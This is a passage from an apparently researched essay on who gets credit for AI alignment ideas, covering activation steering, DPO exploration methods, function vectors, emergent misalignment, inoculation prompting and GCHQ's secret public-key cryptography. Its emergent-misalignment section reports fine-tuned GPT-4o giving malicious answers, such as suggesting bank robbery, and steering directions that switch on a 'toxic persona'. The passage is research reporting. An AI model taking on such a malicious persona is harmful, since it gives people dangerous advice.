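The large AI companies had little part in this contest. Subramani and Peters worked at a non-profit research institute and Suresh at a small company. Turner's team came from a research training programme, a university and independent work, and Li's from a university. Zou's paper lists two non-profits and seven universities. Microsoft researchers started doing arithmetic with word vectors in 2013, but that was long before language models could hold a conversation.

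Contrastive activation addition is the main exception, since Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, worked at Anthropic. But he wrote it with outsiders, including Turner, so the lab did not arrive independently at an outsider's idea. Rimsky posted early results on the AI Alignment Forum during 2023, and Zou's paper cites three of those posts.

Steering needed much less computing power than training the large dictionaries in Anthropic's sparse autoencoder research. Anyone with access to an open model could extract a vector from two short prompts. This probably explains why outsiders got so far ahead, although a lab could have used steering internally without publishing it.

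Conmy and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, credited Turner's team with activation steering. In *Activation Steering with SAEs* (2024), they wrote that the forum post introduced the method and the preprint expanded on it. They then used sparse autoencoders to decompose Turner's vectors, including an anger vector made by subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger".

A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features split the activation for "Anger" into parts, and the most active feature clearly represented anger. Adding that feature alone produced more angry words than the original vector did, for the same damage to the model's general performance. When Conmy and Nanda kept only the features of the wedding vector that looked relevant, the vector worked notably worse, but removing two features that represented blank spaces improved it. Turner's recipe had added those spaces to make the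 two prompts the same length.

Conmy and Nanda are a good example of a lab team building on outside work without a dispute over priority. They used the same model and prompts as Turner's team, named the source, and measured their improvement against it. But their account of the history starts in 2023 and does not mention Subramani's paper.

Anthropic published its research on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in 2025. By then other researchers were asking how useful steering was. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main methods on the same tasks, including LAT, supervised steering vectors, linear probes and sparse autoencoders. Prompting the model steered it better than any of them. Directions found by subtracting averages did well at detecting concepts, which is closer to the original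 purpose of probes.

Researchers are still refining the method. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering: Steering Less, Achieving More* (2026) cites recent methods for steering several behaviours at once, avoiding side effects, and adapting the vector to each input. Its reference list includes Turner's preprint and another researcher's paper with "steering vectors" in the title, but it has no entry for Subramani.

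## When authors belong to both sides

Contrastive activation addition came from a team that included an Anthropic employee and outsiders. Many alignment papers have mixed teams like this. When two such papers report the same thing, it may make no sense to ask whether the lab or the academics came first.

### Three meanings of affiliation

A paper's affiliation can mean where its authors worked when they had the idea, which institutions the published version lists, or who paid for the work. Suppose a doctoral student has an idea at university in spring, develops it over the summer as an intern at a company, using its computers, and publishes it in autumn under the university's name. The idea and the listed affiliation are academic, but the company funded most of the work.

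One example is *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), the paper on XPO, a variant of DPO. The conference version lists the first author, Tengyang Xie, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, four others at Microsoft Research and one at MIT. But *What Does the Future of AI Model Training Hold?* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues) lists Xie at Microsoft Research, alongside two of the other XPO authors. If Xie was still there when the XPO project began, the work started largely at Microsoft, even though the published affiliations are only partly Microsoft's. A post from IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, credits XPO to a team from Microsoft Research and MIT and omits the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

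### Three exploration methods in three days

XPO was one of three nearly identical methods that appeared at the end of May 2024. All three address a weakness of online DPO, a training method in which a model keeps writing new answers, a person or an AI system compares them, and the model trains on the results. The model mostly writes answers it already gives a high probability. If the best answer starts out very unlikely, the model may never write it, and then the comparisons can't include it.

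Xie and colleagues constructed a problem with only two possible answers and proved that online DPO with β = 0.01 may go about 134,000 rounds on it without getting close to the best result.

The other two methods are value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), by Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), who had posted a preprint in 2024, and SELM, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. In its simplest form, the shared idea is to add one term to the DPO loss:

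loss = DPO loss + α × β × average of log π(y|x)

The average is over answers y from a comparison model, which is the reference model in XPO and SELM. The number α sets the strength of the new term (XPO folds β into α). Training minimizes the loss, so the term lowers the probability of familiar answers and leaves more for unfamiliar ones.

The term comes from optimism, the reinforcement learning rule of acting on the most optimistic reward function that fits the data. Doing so either earns a high reward or produces feedback that corrects the mistake. Here, a reward function is optimistic if the best possible model would score far above the comparison model. DPO's derivation gives both scores. The best model's average reward, minus its KL penalty, is β log Z(x), and every answer's reward contains the same β log Z(x). Subtracting the comparison model's average reward therefore cancels it, just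 as in DPO. This leaves −β times the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the comparison model's answers. The reference model is frozen, so the only way to increase this quantity is to lower the average of log π(y|x), which is what the new term does.

Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and people have compared only A and B. One candidate model gives 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives 40%, 20% and 40%. Both make A twice as likely as B, so their DPO losses are equal. But the average of log π over the reference model's answers is −1.00 for the first candidate and −1.23 for the second. The new term therefore favours the second, which writes C four times as often. If people later compare C with other answers and dislike it, the DPO loss lowers its probability.

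| Method | First public | Authors at companies | Authors at universities | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | 29 May | Six at Google | Three at Carnegie Mellon | Two from the current model |
| SELM | 29 May | Five at Microsoft | Three at Northwestern, one at Peking | One new answer and two from the dataset |
| XPO | 31 May | Four at Microsoft | One at Wisconsin-Madison, one at MIT | One from the current model, one from the reference model |

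Companies employed 15 of the 24 authors. XPO and SELM both had authors at Microsoft but none in common, so the coincidence was as much within Microsoft as between companies and universities.

Even these author counts depend on the version of the paper. SELM has seven authors in a 2024 workshop listing and nine in the revised paper. Both added authors worked at universities.

The three papers appeared within two days of each other, so copying is very unlikely. Xie and colleagues call the other two "concurrent and independent" and compare those papers' results with their own. Only the first version of SELM was independent of XPO, because in the revised version Zhang and colleagues credit XPO with the first analysis of how much data an online version of DPO needs and use its proof technique for an analysis of their own.

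The papers have different strengths. XPO's guarantee covers the widest range of problems, though its experiment was only a proof of concept. SELM has more practical evidence. It raised two open models' scores by 16 and 12 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI system compares answers. VPO also works on a fixed dataset if the sign of the new term is reversed, which makes the model cautious instead of adventurous.

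Later researchers treat the three as a family. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, put them in common notation and found related weaknesses. In one of their examples, the comparison model mostly gives the best answer, and the other two answers are equally bad. VPO explores the bad answers because it is uncertain how they compare with the best one. But VPO draws both answers in each comparison from the current model, so it keeps comparing the bad answers with each other. With a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for about 11,000 rounds.

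XPO avoids this problem by drawing one answer from the reference model. But if the reference model's answers are poor, the new answer nearly always wins, and the model being trained learns very little from the comparison.

### Function vectors and task vectors

Seven months earlier, two other teams had found that a language model can condense examples of a task into a single vector. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow". Picking up a rule from the prompt like this, without retraining, is called in-context learning.

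Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, recorded the activation at the last arrow, partway through the network. For this recording, they replaced the real query with an unrelated word, such as "Plum", so that the activation could not depend on the real query. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and substituted the recorded activation at the arrow. Across 18 kinds of task, the model kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy it had with examples. Without examples or the recorded activation, accuracy was 10 to 20%.

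They also gave the model examples of one task and a vector from another. In the three pairs of tasks they report, the model carried out the vector's task 77%, 78% and 95% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) began with a similar test in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They averaged the activations at the end of many prompts about antonyms and added the average to the model's activations on a new prompt without examples, which made the model produce the right antonym 24% of the time. To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They gave the model examples with scrambled answers, restored one head's usual output, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

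In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they added up the average outputs of the ten most influential heads to get a function vector. Adding this vector raised accuracy on six tasks, with no examples in the prompt, from 5.5% to 57.5%, while the simple average reached 9.5%. They could also combine vectors. Given a list of countries, the model named the last country's capital 60% of the time with a vector built by adding and subtracting three others, compared with 32% with ten examples in the prompt.

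The two teams made the same basic discovery but used different methods. Hendel's team replaced a whole activation, whereas Todd's added a vector made from selected heads. Todd's team describes the other vector as a "cousin" that Hendel's team observed independently. Hendel's team doesn't mention function vectors and names a different paper, by Merullo and others, as concurrent work.

The weight differences that Hendrycks had raised with Turner's team were already called "task vectors." Hendel's team knew this and reused the name because the motivation was similar. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies Hendel's task vectors and mentions function vectors as concurrent work.

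Judged by the funding they acknowledge, Hendel's team was more traditionally academic than Todd's, even though it included Google employees. Hendel was at Tel Aviv University, Geva at Google DeepMind, and Globerson at both Tel Aviv and Google. Their team acknowledges funding from the European Research Council, a public body. Todd and all his co-authors were at Northeastern University. They had public money too, along with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a private funder, and computing resources from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind representation engineering.

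Google's involvement also gave Hendel's team no obvious technical advantage, because both teams experimented on openly available models, including GPT-J.

### Emergent misalignment

Access mattered more in June 2025, when OpenAI and a team outside it both found directions that control emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of training a model to do something narrowly bad. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it earlier that year when GPT-4o, which they had trained to write insecure code, began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In one of OpenAI's later experiments, a version of the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

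In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then steered the model with each feature in turn and narrowed the set to ten.

The most effective feature responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

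Anna Soligo and three colleagues posted their paper a few days before OpenAI's. As Wang and colleagues describe it, Soligo's team subtracted a model's average activation over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models improved them. This method is much the same as contrastive activation addition and needs no sparse autoencoder, though a sparse autoencoder can suggest what a direction represents. OpenAI's team also reports making faster progress with a sparse autoencoder than with simpler methods.

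The two papers reached a very similar finding by different methods. OpenAI's team described Soligo's paper and two others as concurrent work that supported its results. One of the other two, led by Edward Turner (not the Alex Turner of activation addition), showed that researchers could study the effect in models with as few as 500 million parameters.

As with sparse autoencoders, the people working on this problem knew each other. Two of Soligo's three co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind, so it would be misleading to call this a contest between a lab and academics. The OpenAI paper's authors all worked at OpenAI, but they thank Trenton Bricken and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic for feedback. They also thank Owain Evans, who co-authored both the paper reporting the original discovery and the third concurrent paper.

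The teams had very different access to the models. OpenAI's researchers could read GPT-4o's activations and use part of its original training data. They also had versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model, without the usual safety training, so they could check whether that training caused the effect. Outsiders could pay to train GPT-4o further through OpenAI's service, but they couldn't examine the model's internals.

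Open models have since let outsiders study similar questions. At the University of Bonn, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The same three attention heads were among the five most influential in every version. Restoring the top five heads' original outputs reduced misaligned answers from 51% to 13% in the finance version, but only from 39% to 23% in the medical one. Haseeb and Tahir, who work at a university in Lahore, credit Soligo's team with finding the shared directions.

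### People who move

Ideas also move between organisations when people change jobs. Hoagy Cunningham was first author of the outside paper on sparse autoencoders in September 2023 and a co-author of Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024. The later work cannot be treated as independent of the outsiders, since one of them helped write it. The move does not change who published first in 2023, but it makes later papers poor evidence of what Anthropic would have done alone.

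Internships and fellowships have a similar effect without a permanent move. A company can give a student computing power and supervision for a few months, and the student then takes what they have learned back to a university. MATS, the training programme behind much of the early work on steering, pairs newcomers with mentors, some of whom work at labs. Soligo's project came out of MATS, with Nanda as mentor.

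Anthropic runs a fellows programme, which pays outside researchers to work with its staff on safety projects. Fellows led the research on persona vectors that Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic funded and supervised the work, but the people who did most of it were not ordinary employees.

These arrangements make it easier for researchers to hear about similar projects before publication. That can prevent duplication, but it can also make it harder to prove that work was done independently. An intern who has seen a company's unfinished project may later be unable to say which ideas came from it.

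### Releasing together

Instead of racing, two teams that discover they are working on the same thing can agree to publish at the same time and describe each other's work as concurrent. Neither team then has to prove that it would have finished without the other's paper.

In October 2025 two teams released papers on inoculation prompting, a way to stop a model from learning unwanted behaviour from flawed training data. The training prompts explicitly ask for that behaviour, such as writing insecure code when the data contains it. The model is then less likely to learn to write such code by default, and developers leave the request out when people use the model. Betley's team had already found that insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment if the training prompts asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

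Daniel Tan led one of the teams, and Nevan Wichers led the other, which included Samuel Marks and Fabien Roger of Anthropic. Both papers have "Inoculation Prompting" in the title, and Marks announced them in a single post. Two teams are unlikely to choose such an unusual name by chance, so they must have been in contact before publication. Readers can't tell from the shared name and announcement who approached whom or which team had the idea first, but those questions are less important because a reader who finds one paper through the announcement also finds the other.

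When two teams coordinate, the one that finishes first has to wait and trust the other not to borrow from what it has seen. Coordination also can't protect either team from a third that doesn't know about the agreement. The arrangement is most convincing if each team records its main results before reading the other's draft.

### Whether the sides still matter

The three exploration methods are the best argument for not assigning authors to sides at all. Each team had members at both companies and universities, and two of the teams shared an employer but no authors. Once the authors' names and the dates are given, calling the result a win for labs or for academics adds no information.

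The argument is weaker when one organisation controls something the other team needs, because adding a professor to the author list does not change who owns the computers or the model. In 2023 Anthropic could train its sparse autoencoder on far more examples than the outside team. OpenAI could look for a toxic persona in GPT-4o, while Soligo's team had to work with open models.

A company can usually delay or block a paper that its employees helped write, even if the first author is a student elsewhere. Universities rarely delay or block their researchers' papers.

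Knowing who controlled the model, the data, the computing power and the decision to publish is therefore more informative than knowing who employed the authors. The teams that studied task vectors and function vectors differed little in this respect, because both used open models. The teams that studied emergent misalignment differed greatly, because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the kind of experiment that Soligo's team ran, but only OpenAI can let someone check for the toxic persona inside GPT-4o.

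## What unpublished lab work counts for

A company can develop a method and tell nobody. If an academic later publishes the same method, someone at the company may claim to have had it first, and the claim may be true. As an argument for priority, it runs:

1. Whoever has an idea first deserves priority for it.
2. The lab had this idea first.
3. The lab's internal records prove this.
4. The lab therefore has priority, even if it published second or never.

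The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. But outsiders usually cannot inspect the records, and a vague note can look like the finished method to a reader who already knows how the method works. Merton held that scientists earn credit by disclosing what they find, so on his view a scientist who has an idea first but keeps it private earns no priority.

The classic test of this argument comes from cryptography, where a secret agency made a discovery years before the academics who became famous for it. The agency later released its papers.

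### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key. In public-key cryptography, the recipient announces one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key for decoding it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described a practical version, RSA. In December 1997 the British intelligence agency GCHQ announced that three of its employees had made the same discoveries earlier.

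James Ellis had the idea first. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone at GCHQ thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report about a system in which the recipient adds noise to the phone line and subtracts it from what arrives. An eavesdropper hears only noise, although the sender has no key. Ellis saw that the recipient could take part in the encoding, and one night in bed he worked out, in a few minutes, that written messages could use the same principle. His internal paper of January 1970 proved that such a system could exist, but the proof relied on impossibly large look-up tables, so it did not show that anyone could build one.

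Clifford Cocks, who had just joined GCHQ from Cambridge, found a practical system in 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out their product, N. The sender writes the message as a number, M, and calculates

C = M^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. An eavesdropper can know both N and C. Recovering M requires P and Q, and nobody has a fast way to find them from N on an ordinary computer if they are large enough.

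Suppose P is 5 and Q is 7, so N is 35. The message 2 becomes 2^35 mod 35, which is 18. To decode it, the recipient needs a number P′ such that P × P′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1, and a number Q′ such that Q × Q′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by P − 1. Here P′ is 5 and Q′ is 3. Dividing 18^5 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and so does dividing 18^3 by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both results is 2, the original message.

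RSA encodes the message as M^e mod N, and the recipient can choose e. Cocks's system is the special case in which e equals N. With e = 5, the same message becomes 32 instead of 18, and encoding takes less computation. Ellis called the two systems "variants of the same method", and an engineer could turn one into the other by changing e and the matching decoding key. The two systems are far more alike than SLiC-HF and DPO are.

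The third employee, Malcolm Williamson, found what is now called Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Two people agree publicly on a number x and a modulus q. One chooses a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, and the other chooses a secret number b and sends x^b mod q. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, so both get x^(ab) mod q, which they can use as a key.

| Idea | GCHQ's internal paper | Academic publication |
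|---|---|---|
| Encoding without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| RSA, or a special case of it | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
| Knapsack encryption | None | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 |

GCHQ's lead was much smaller for key exchange than for the other two ideas. Williamson had described a related but slower method in January 1974, but his paper on key exchange itself is only three months older than Diffie and Hellman's. Ellis wrote that Williamson had thought of it much earlier. *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) puts Williamson several years ahead, which is true of the 1974 scheme but depends on Ellis's memory for key exchange itself.

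### What the GCHQ papers could prove

At first outsiders had only electronic copies. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) reports that GCHQ's code-making branch said the copies were unedited but would not supply the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, found this "thoroughly unsatisfactory" because nobody could rule out that someone had improved the wording or the dates. Hellman also objected that nobody could verify the claim.

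Better evidence came later, when GCHQ's director, Robert Hannigan, published two of Ellis's 1970 papers to accompany a speech at MIT, as The Aperiodical reported. Scans of Ellis's and Cocks's main papers closely match the typed versions, apart from formatting and small errors. However, Williamson's 1974 paper describes Cocks's system as sending two bits for every bit of the message, which Cocks's released note does not mention. Williamson may have been counting the key as well, or he may have seen a fuller version of the note.

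Few experts now doubt GCHQ's claim. Diffie accepted it as a parallel invention and had heard hints of it since the early 1980s. He once visited Ellis, who was still bound by secrecy and could say little. According to Steven Levy's book *Crypto*, Ellis did tell him, "You did more with it than we did."

The American NSA made a similar claim with much less evidence. Its director, Bobby Inman, said the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s and classified them, but Campbell notes that nobody has ever substantiated this. Historians treat the two claims very differently because GCHQ could produce dated papers with equations in them.

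Even good records may not show how much an organisation understood. In one of his papers, Williamson admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption". He had no proof that it was secure and wanted help from someone who knew more number theory. Campbell points out that an academic could have asked anyone in the world, while Williamson could ask only colleagues with clearance.

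Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, accepts that GCHQ found the mathematics first but argues that it never understood its significance. Armies distribute keys through a chain of command, so GCHQ had less reason than a business to care about secure messages between strangers. Schneier says GCHQ did not think of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, or see its invention as a way to manage keys. Ellis's account contradicts the claim about key management, since it begins with the armed forces' trouble handling huge quantities of keys. But Ellis wrote it long after Diffie and Hellman had made that use obvious, and he may have remembered his motive as clearer than it was.

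### The history of an idea and the credit for it

Nearly everyone accepts that Ellis and Cocks were first, but the algorithm is still called RSA. In *Work on Cryptography*, Hellman defends this by citing the "well established rule that credit goes to the first to publish". He thanks the researchers who worked in secret but finds it hard to say what credit they deserve.

Hellman has an obvious interest in the rule, but he also took risks to follow it. Colleagues had warned him that NSA, with its enormous budget, would already know anything he discovered and would classify anything good. When he and others began to publish, some officials wanted such papers to be secret from the moment they were written, and there was talk of prosecution under arms-export law. At a symposium in 1977, Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman to present two papers himself, because a long court case would harm a student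 more than a tenured professor. His co-authors, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, stood silently beside him so that the audience would know whose work it was.

Nearly all the benefits also came from publication. Campbell spoke to a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms-control treaties, who first read about digital signatures in *Scientific American* and started work at once. By 1986 RSA was running in sealed boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site, and GCHQ's earlier, unpublished work had contributed nothing to this.

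The solution is to treat the history of an idea and the credit for it as separate questions. Historians should name Ellis as the first to think of public-key cryptography, unless the NSA ever produces an older paper. Scientists deciding whom to reward can still choose Diffie and Hellman, because they made the idea public. Institutions have mostly adopted this approach. The U.S. Department of Defense's tribute *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman with introducing the field and also records the secret British work. In 2010 the engineering society IEEE honoured Ellis, Cocks and Williamson with a Milestone award.

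This seems hard on Cocks, who was not free to publish. Priority is not a measure of talent, though, and we can admire what Cocks did in 1973 without thinking less of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. A company that keeps a method secret for commercial advantage has less reason to complain, since it chose that advantage over credit. Its employees may be closer to Cocks's position if their managers refused to let them publish.

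Secrecy can also misdirect credit inside an organisation. Ellis described Williamson's key exchange to colleagues so often that many of them thought Ellis had invented it, although he named Williamson each time. He corrected the mistake in his history. Outsiders could not have corrected it, because they did not know about it.

### How patent law handled private inventions

American patent officials and judges spent decades hearing claims of this kind under the old first-to-invent rule. They required evidence beyond the inventor's own word, such as a witnessed notebook or testimony from a colleague who had seen the device work.

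The courts also required the inventor to have had a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", so a promising direction was not enough. An inventor who met this standard but built the invention more slowly than a rival could still win by showing that they had worked on it steadily since before the rival thought of it.

An earlier inventor could still lose by having "abandoned, suppressed, or concealed" the invention, an exception to the rule that would trouble most labs. In *Peeler v. Miller* (1976), an employee of the chemical company Monsanto finished his invention about four years before Monsanto applied for a patent, and a rival applied in the meantime. The court ruled for the rival because four years was too long to wait without a good excuse. Judges were especially suspicious of inventors who came forward only after hearing of a competitor, which is also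 when a lab is most likely to mention its unpublished work.

By these standards, Cocks had a complete invention and a dated paper, but GCHQ kept it secret for 24 years. A lab would have a respectable case for priority if it had run a method, kept the results and published six months later, but not if it had only discussed the method.

Such hearings were slow and rare. Clancy calculates that the decisions made between 1998 and 2014 would amount to about 0.02% of successful patent applications, even if every one had involved a real double invention. In 3.5% of the cases, the patent office found that the two inventions did not conflict. Alignment research has no such hearings, so a lab's claim to an unpublished method usually goes untested.

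### OpenAI, DeepSeek and o1

The best-known recent statement by a lab about its own unpublished ideas is more about training models to reason than about alignment. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The company said it had used reinforcement learning but did not publish the details. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model of similar ability, with a paper on how DeepSeek made it. Mark Chen, who helped lead research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that its researchers had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found while developing o1.

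Chen claimed that DeepSeek had worked independently and that OpenAI had found the ideas first. The first claim is believable because OpenAI had nothing to gain by conceding it. The second flatters OpenAI, but o1 had been in public use for four months, and a working model is much better evidence than an internal note. Still, Chen did not list the ideas, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of DeepSeek's method the company had.

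DeepSeek's independence was also limited. After o1's release, every competitor knew that this kind of training could work, and a team that knows a problem has a solution is more likely to keep looking for one.

That same week, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. His claim need not conflict with Chen's statement, since a team can find a training method by itself and still copy some of its data. DeepSeek denied the accusation. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the AI researcher Huan Sun calls the denial about as convincing as a publication can make it. Lewis Tunstall, of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but took other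 labs' attempts to replicate R1 as a sign that the method works without OpenAI's data. Those labs could test R1 because DeepSeek had published its method, but they could not do the same for o1.

No lab seems to have made a comparable statement about an alignment method. The closest is Tristan Hume's December 2022 comment that Anthropic was already training autoencoders to find sparse codes. Hume wrote it ten months before Anthropic's paper, when nobody knew whether the method would work on language models, so hindsight cannot have influenced it.

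### Why labs hold work back

Large technology companies once attracted academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing. The success of ChatGPT made secrecy more valuable. By early 2024, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers.

The fullest account concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had made it harder to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that strategically sensitive papers on generative AI faced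 a six-month embargo. Papers that might expose a product's weaknesses or give away a commercially valuable technique were particularly hard to publish. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

Alignment research can easily do either of those things. A paper on how to make a chatbot misbehave exposes a weakness, and a cheaper way to train on human preferences is worth money. Six months is also a long time in this field. If Google had held back SLiC-HF for that long, it would have come out in November 2023 instead of May, after both DPO and IPO. The SLiC-HF team would then have looked like the last of the three to train on preferences without reinforcement learning.

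The restrictions may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki Data tracks AI hiring, told Nolan that departures rose as the rules tightened. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two for each one who left. But a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which also keep much of their work private, so the wish to publish can't be the whole explanation. Nolan's sources also mention money, low morale and pressure to work on products.

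OpenAI and Anthropic have publication policies that, as written, favour alignment research. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing but make sharing safety research more important. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish work on making models more capable but does share safety research. Under both policies, someone at the company has to decide whether a method is safety or capabilities work. Preference optimization could count as either, because it makes models both better behaved and more useful.

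Some AI companies publish few papers. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues studied AI "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion. These companies produced about one in every thousand AI papers in 2025, according to a news report on the team's July 2026 preprint, quoted in the blog Roughly Daily. A Chinese news article, 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reports that the study covered 317 companies and counted only papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. The study found 2,077 such papers, and more than half of the companies had none. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

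These figures make labs look more secretive than they are, because the study left out blog posts and technical reports. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on its own website, so such a count could miss one of the best-known papers in interpretability. Labs still have an incentive to keep research secret. Nur Ahmed, a researcher at the University of Arkansas, contrasts AI with the drug industry, where patents protect a published discovery. Google patented parts of the transformer design it published in 2017, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta says nobody paid Google for it.

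*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) tracks five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of experimental papers with an industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The remaining company papers are better documented than before. One explanation the study offers is that companies now mostly release work that no longer gives them an edge. If so, a lab's published papers are a poor guide to what it knows.

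### The safety case for not publishing

Another reason some alignment researchers want certain results withheld is that a published interpretability finding could speed up AI development more than it helps anyone control the resulting systems. Someone who understands how a network works may see how to make it more powerful. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, acknowledges that this had rarely happened but lists some recent exceptions. Researchers had designed new kinds of network after studying induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Others had used the logit lens, a way to read off a model's provisional answer partway through its layers, to make models run faster. The review also counts scaling laws, but these fit poorly because they came from measuring how performance changes with model size and data, not from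 looking inside a model.

Concern about H3, one of the new designs, helped prompt a forum post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. In a discussion under another post, *Interpretability externalities case study*, one participant thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction.

Most of the arguments about publishing appear in the comments on the first post. One commenter thought the case for publishing was simple because very few people work on interpretability and a great many work on making AI more capable, so a paper does proportionally more for the small group. Another replied that interpretability was harmless only because it was still weak. A tool that let someone rewrite a game-playing network as ordinary code would help people both control and improve networks, the commenter argued, and nobody could say in advance which it would help more.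 A third quoted an argument against secrecy, which held that tools get better when thousands of people use and fix them, so it would be worth having powerful AI six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models.

The case for withholding is strongest for a tool that explains a whole network, which nobody had when these comments were written. It is much weaker for a typical paper on steering or sparse autoencoders. Withholding also does harm beyond slowing research. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) points out that open publication gives outsiders some view of what labs are working on, which they need to hold labs to account.

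A lab's motive for hiding a method makes little difference to its priority claim, because the method is equally hard to check whether the lab is protecting the world or its profits. Outsiders often can't tell which motive is at work. The commenters could not agree on whether Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to help make the company's models more capable. Some supporters of secrecy would share results privately among researchers at several organisations who promise not to use them to build stronger AI. That would at least create witnesses outside the lab, although an academic who needs publications would gain little from joining.

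### Hidden inventions and ideas in outline

Secrecy can lead outsiders to credit labs with too little. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) discusses model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many questions. An earlier survey reported that its authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions" to several such attacks. Companies have good reason to defend their models but little reason to explain how, so defences may exist that no paper mentions. A history of the subject based on published papers would include many attacks and few defences, and might credit an academic with a defence that a company had used for years.

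Hidden work can also lead people to repeat it. In 2000 the US patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months rather than only once granted. Clancy cites a study in which this led to 5 to 15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. Earlier disclosure evidently prevented some duplication, but most of the overlap had other causes. Long isolation may instead make duplication less likely. When the First World War cut scientists off from the enemy's journals, the two sides' research topics diverged. If labs and academics stop reading each other's work, some of what labs hide may stay undiscovered elsewhere for decades.

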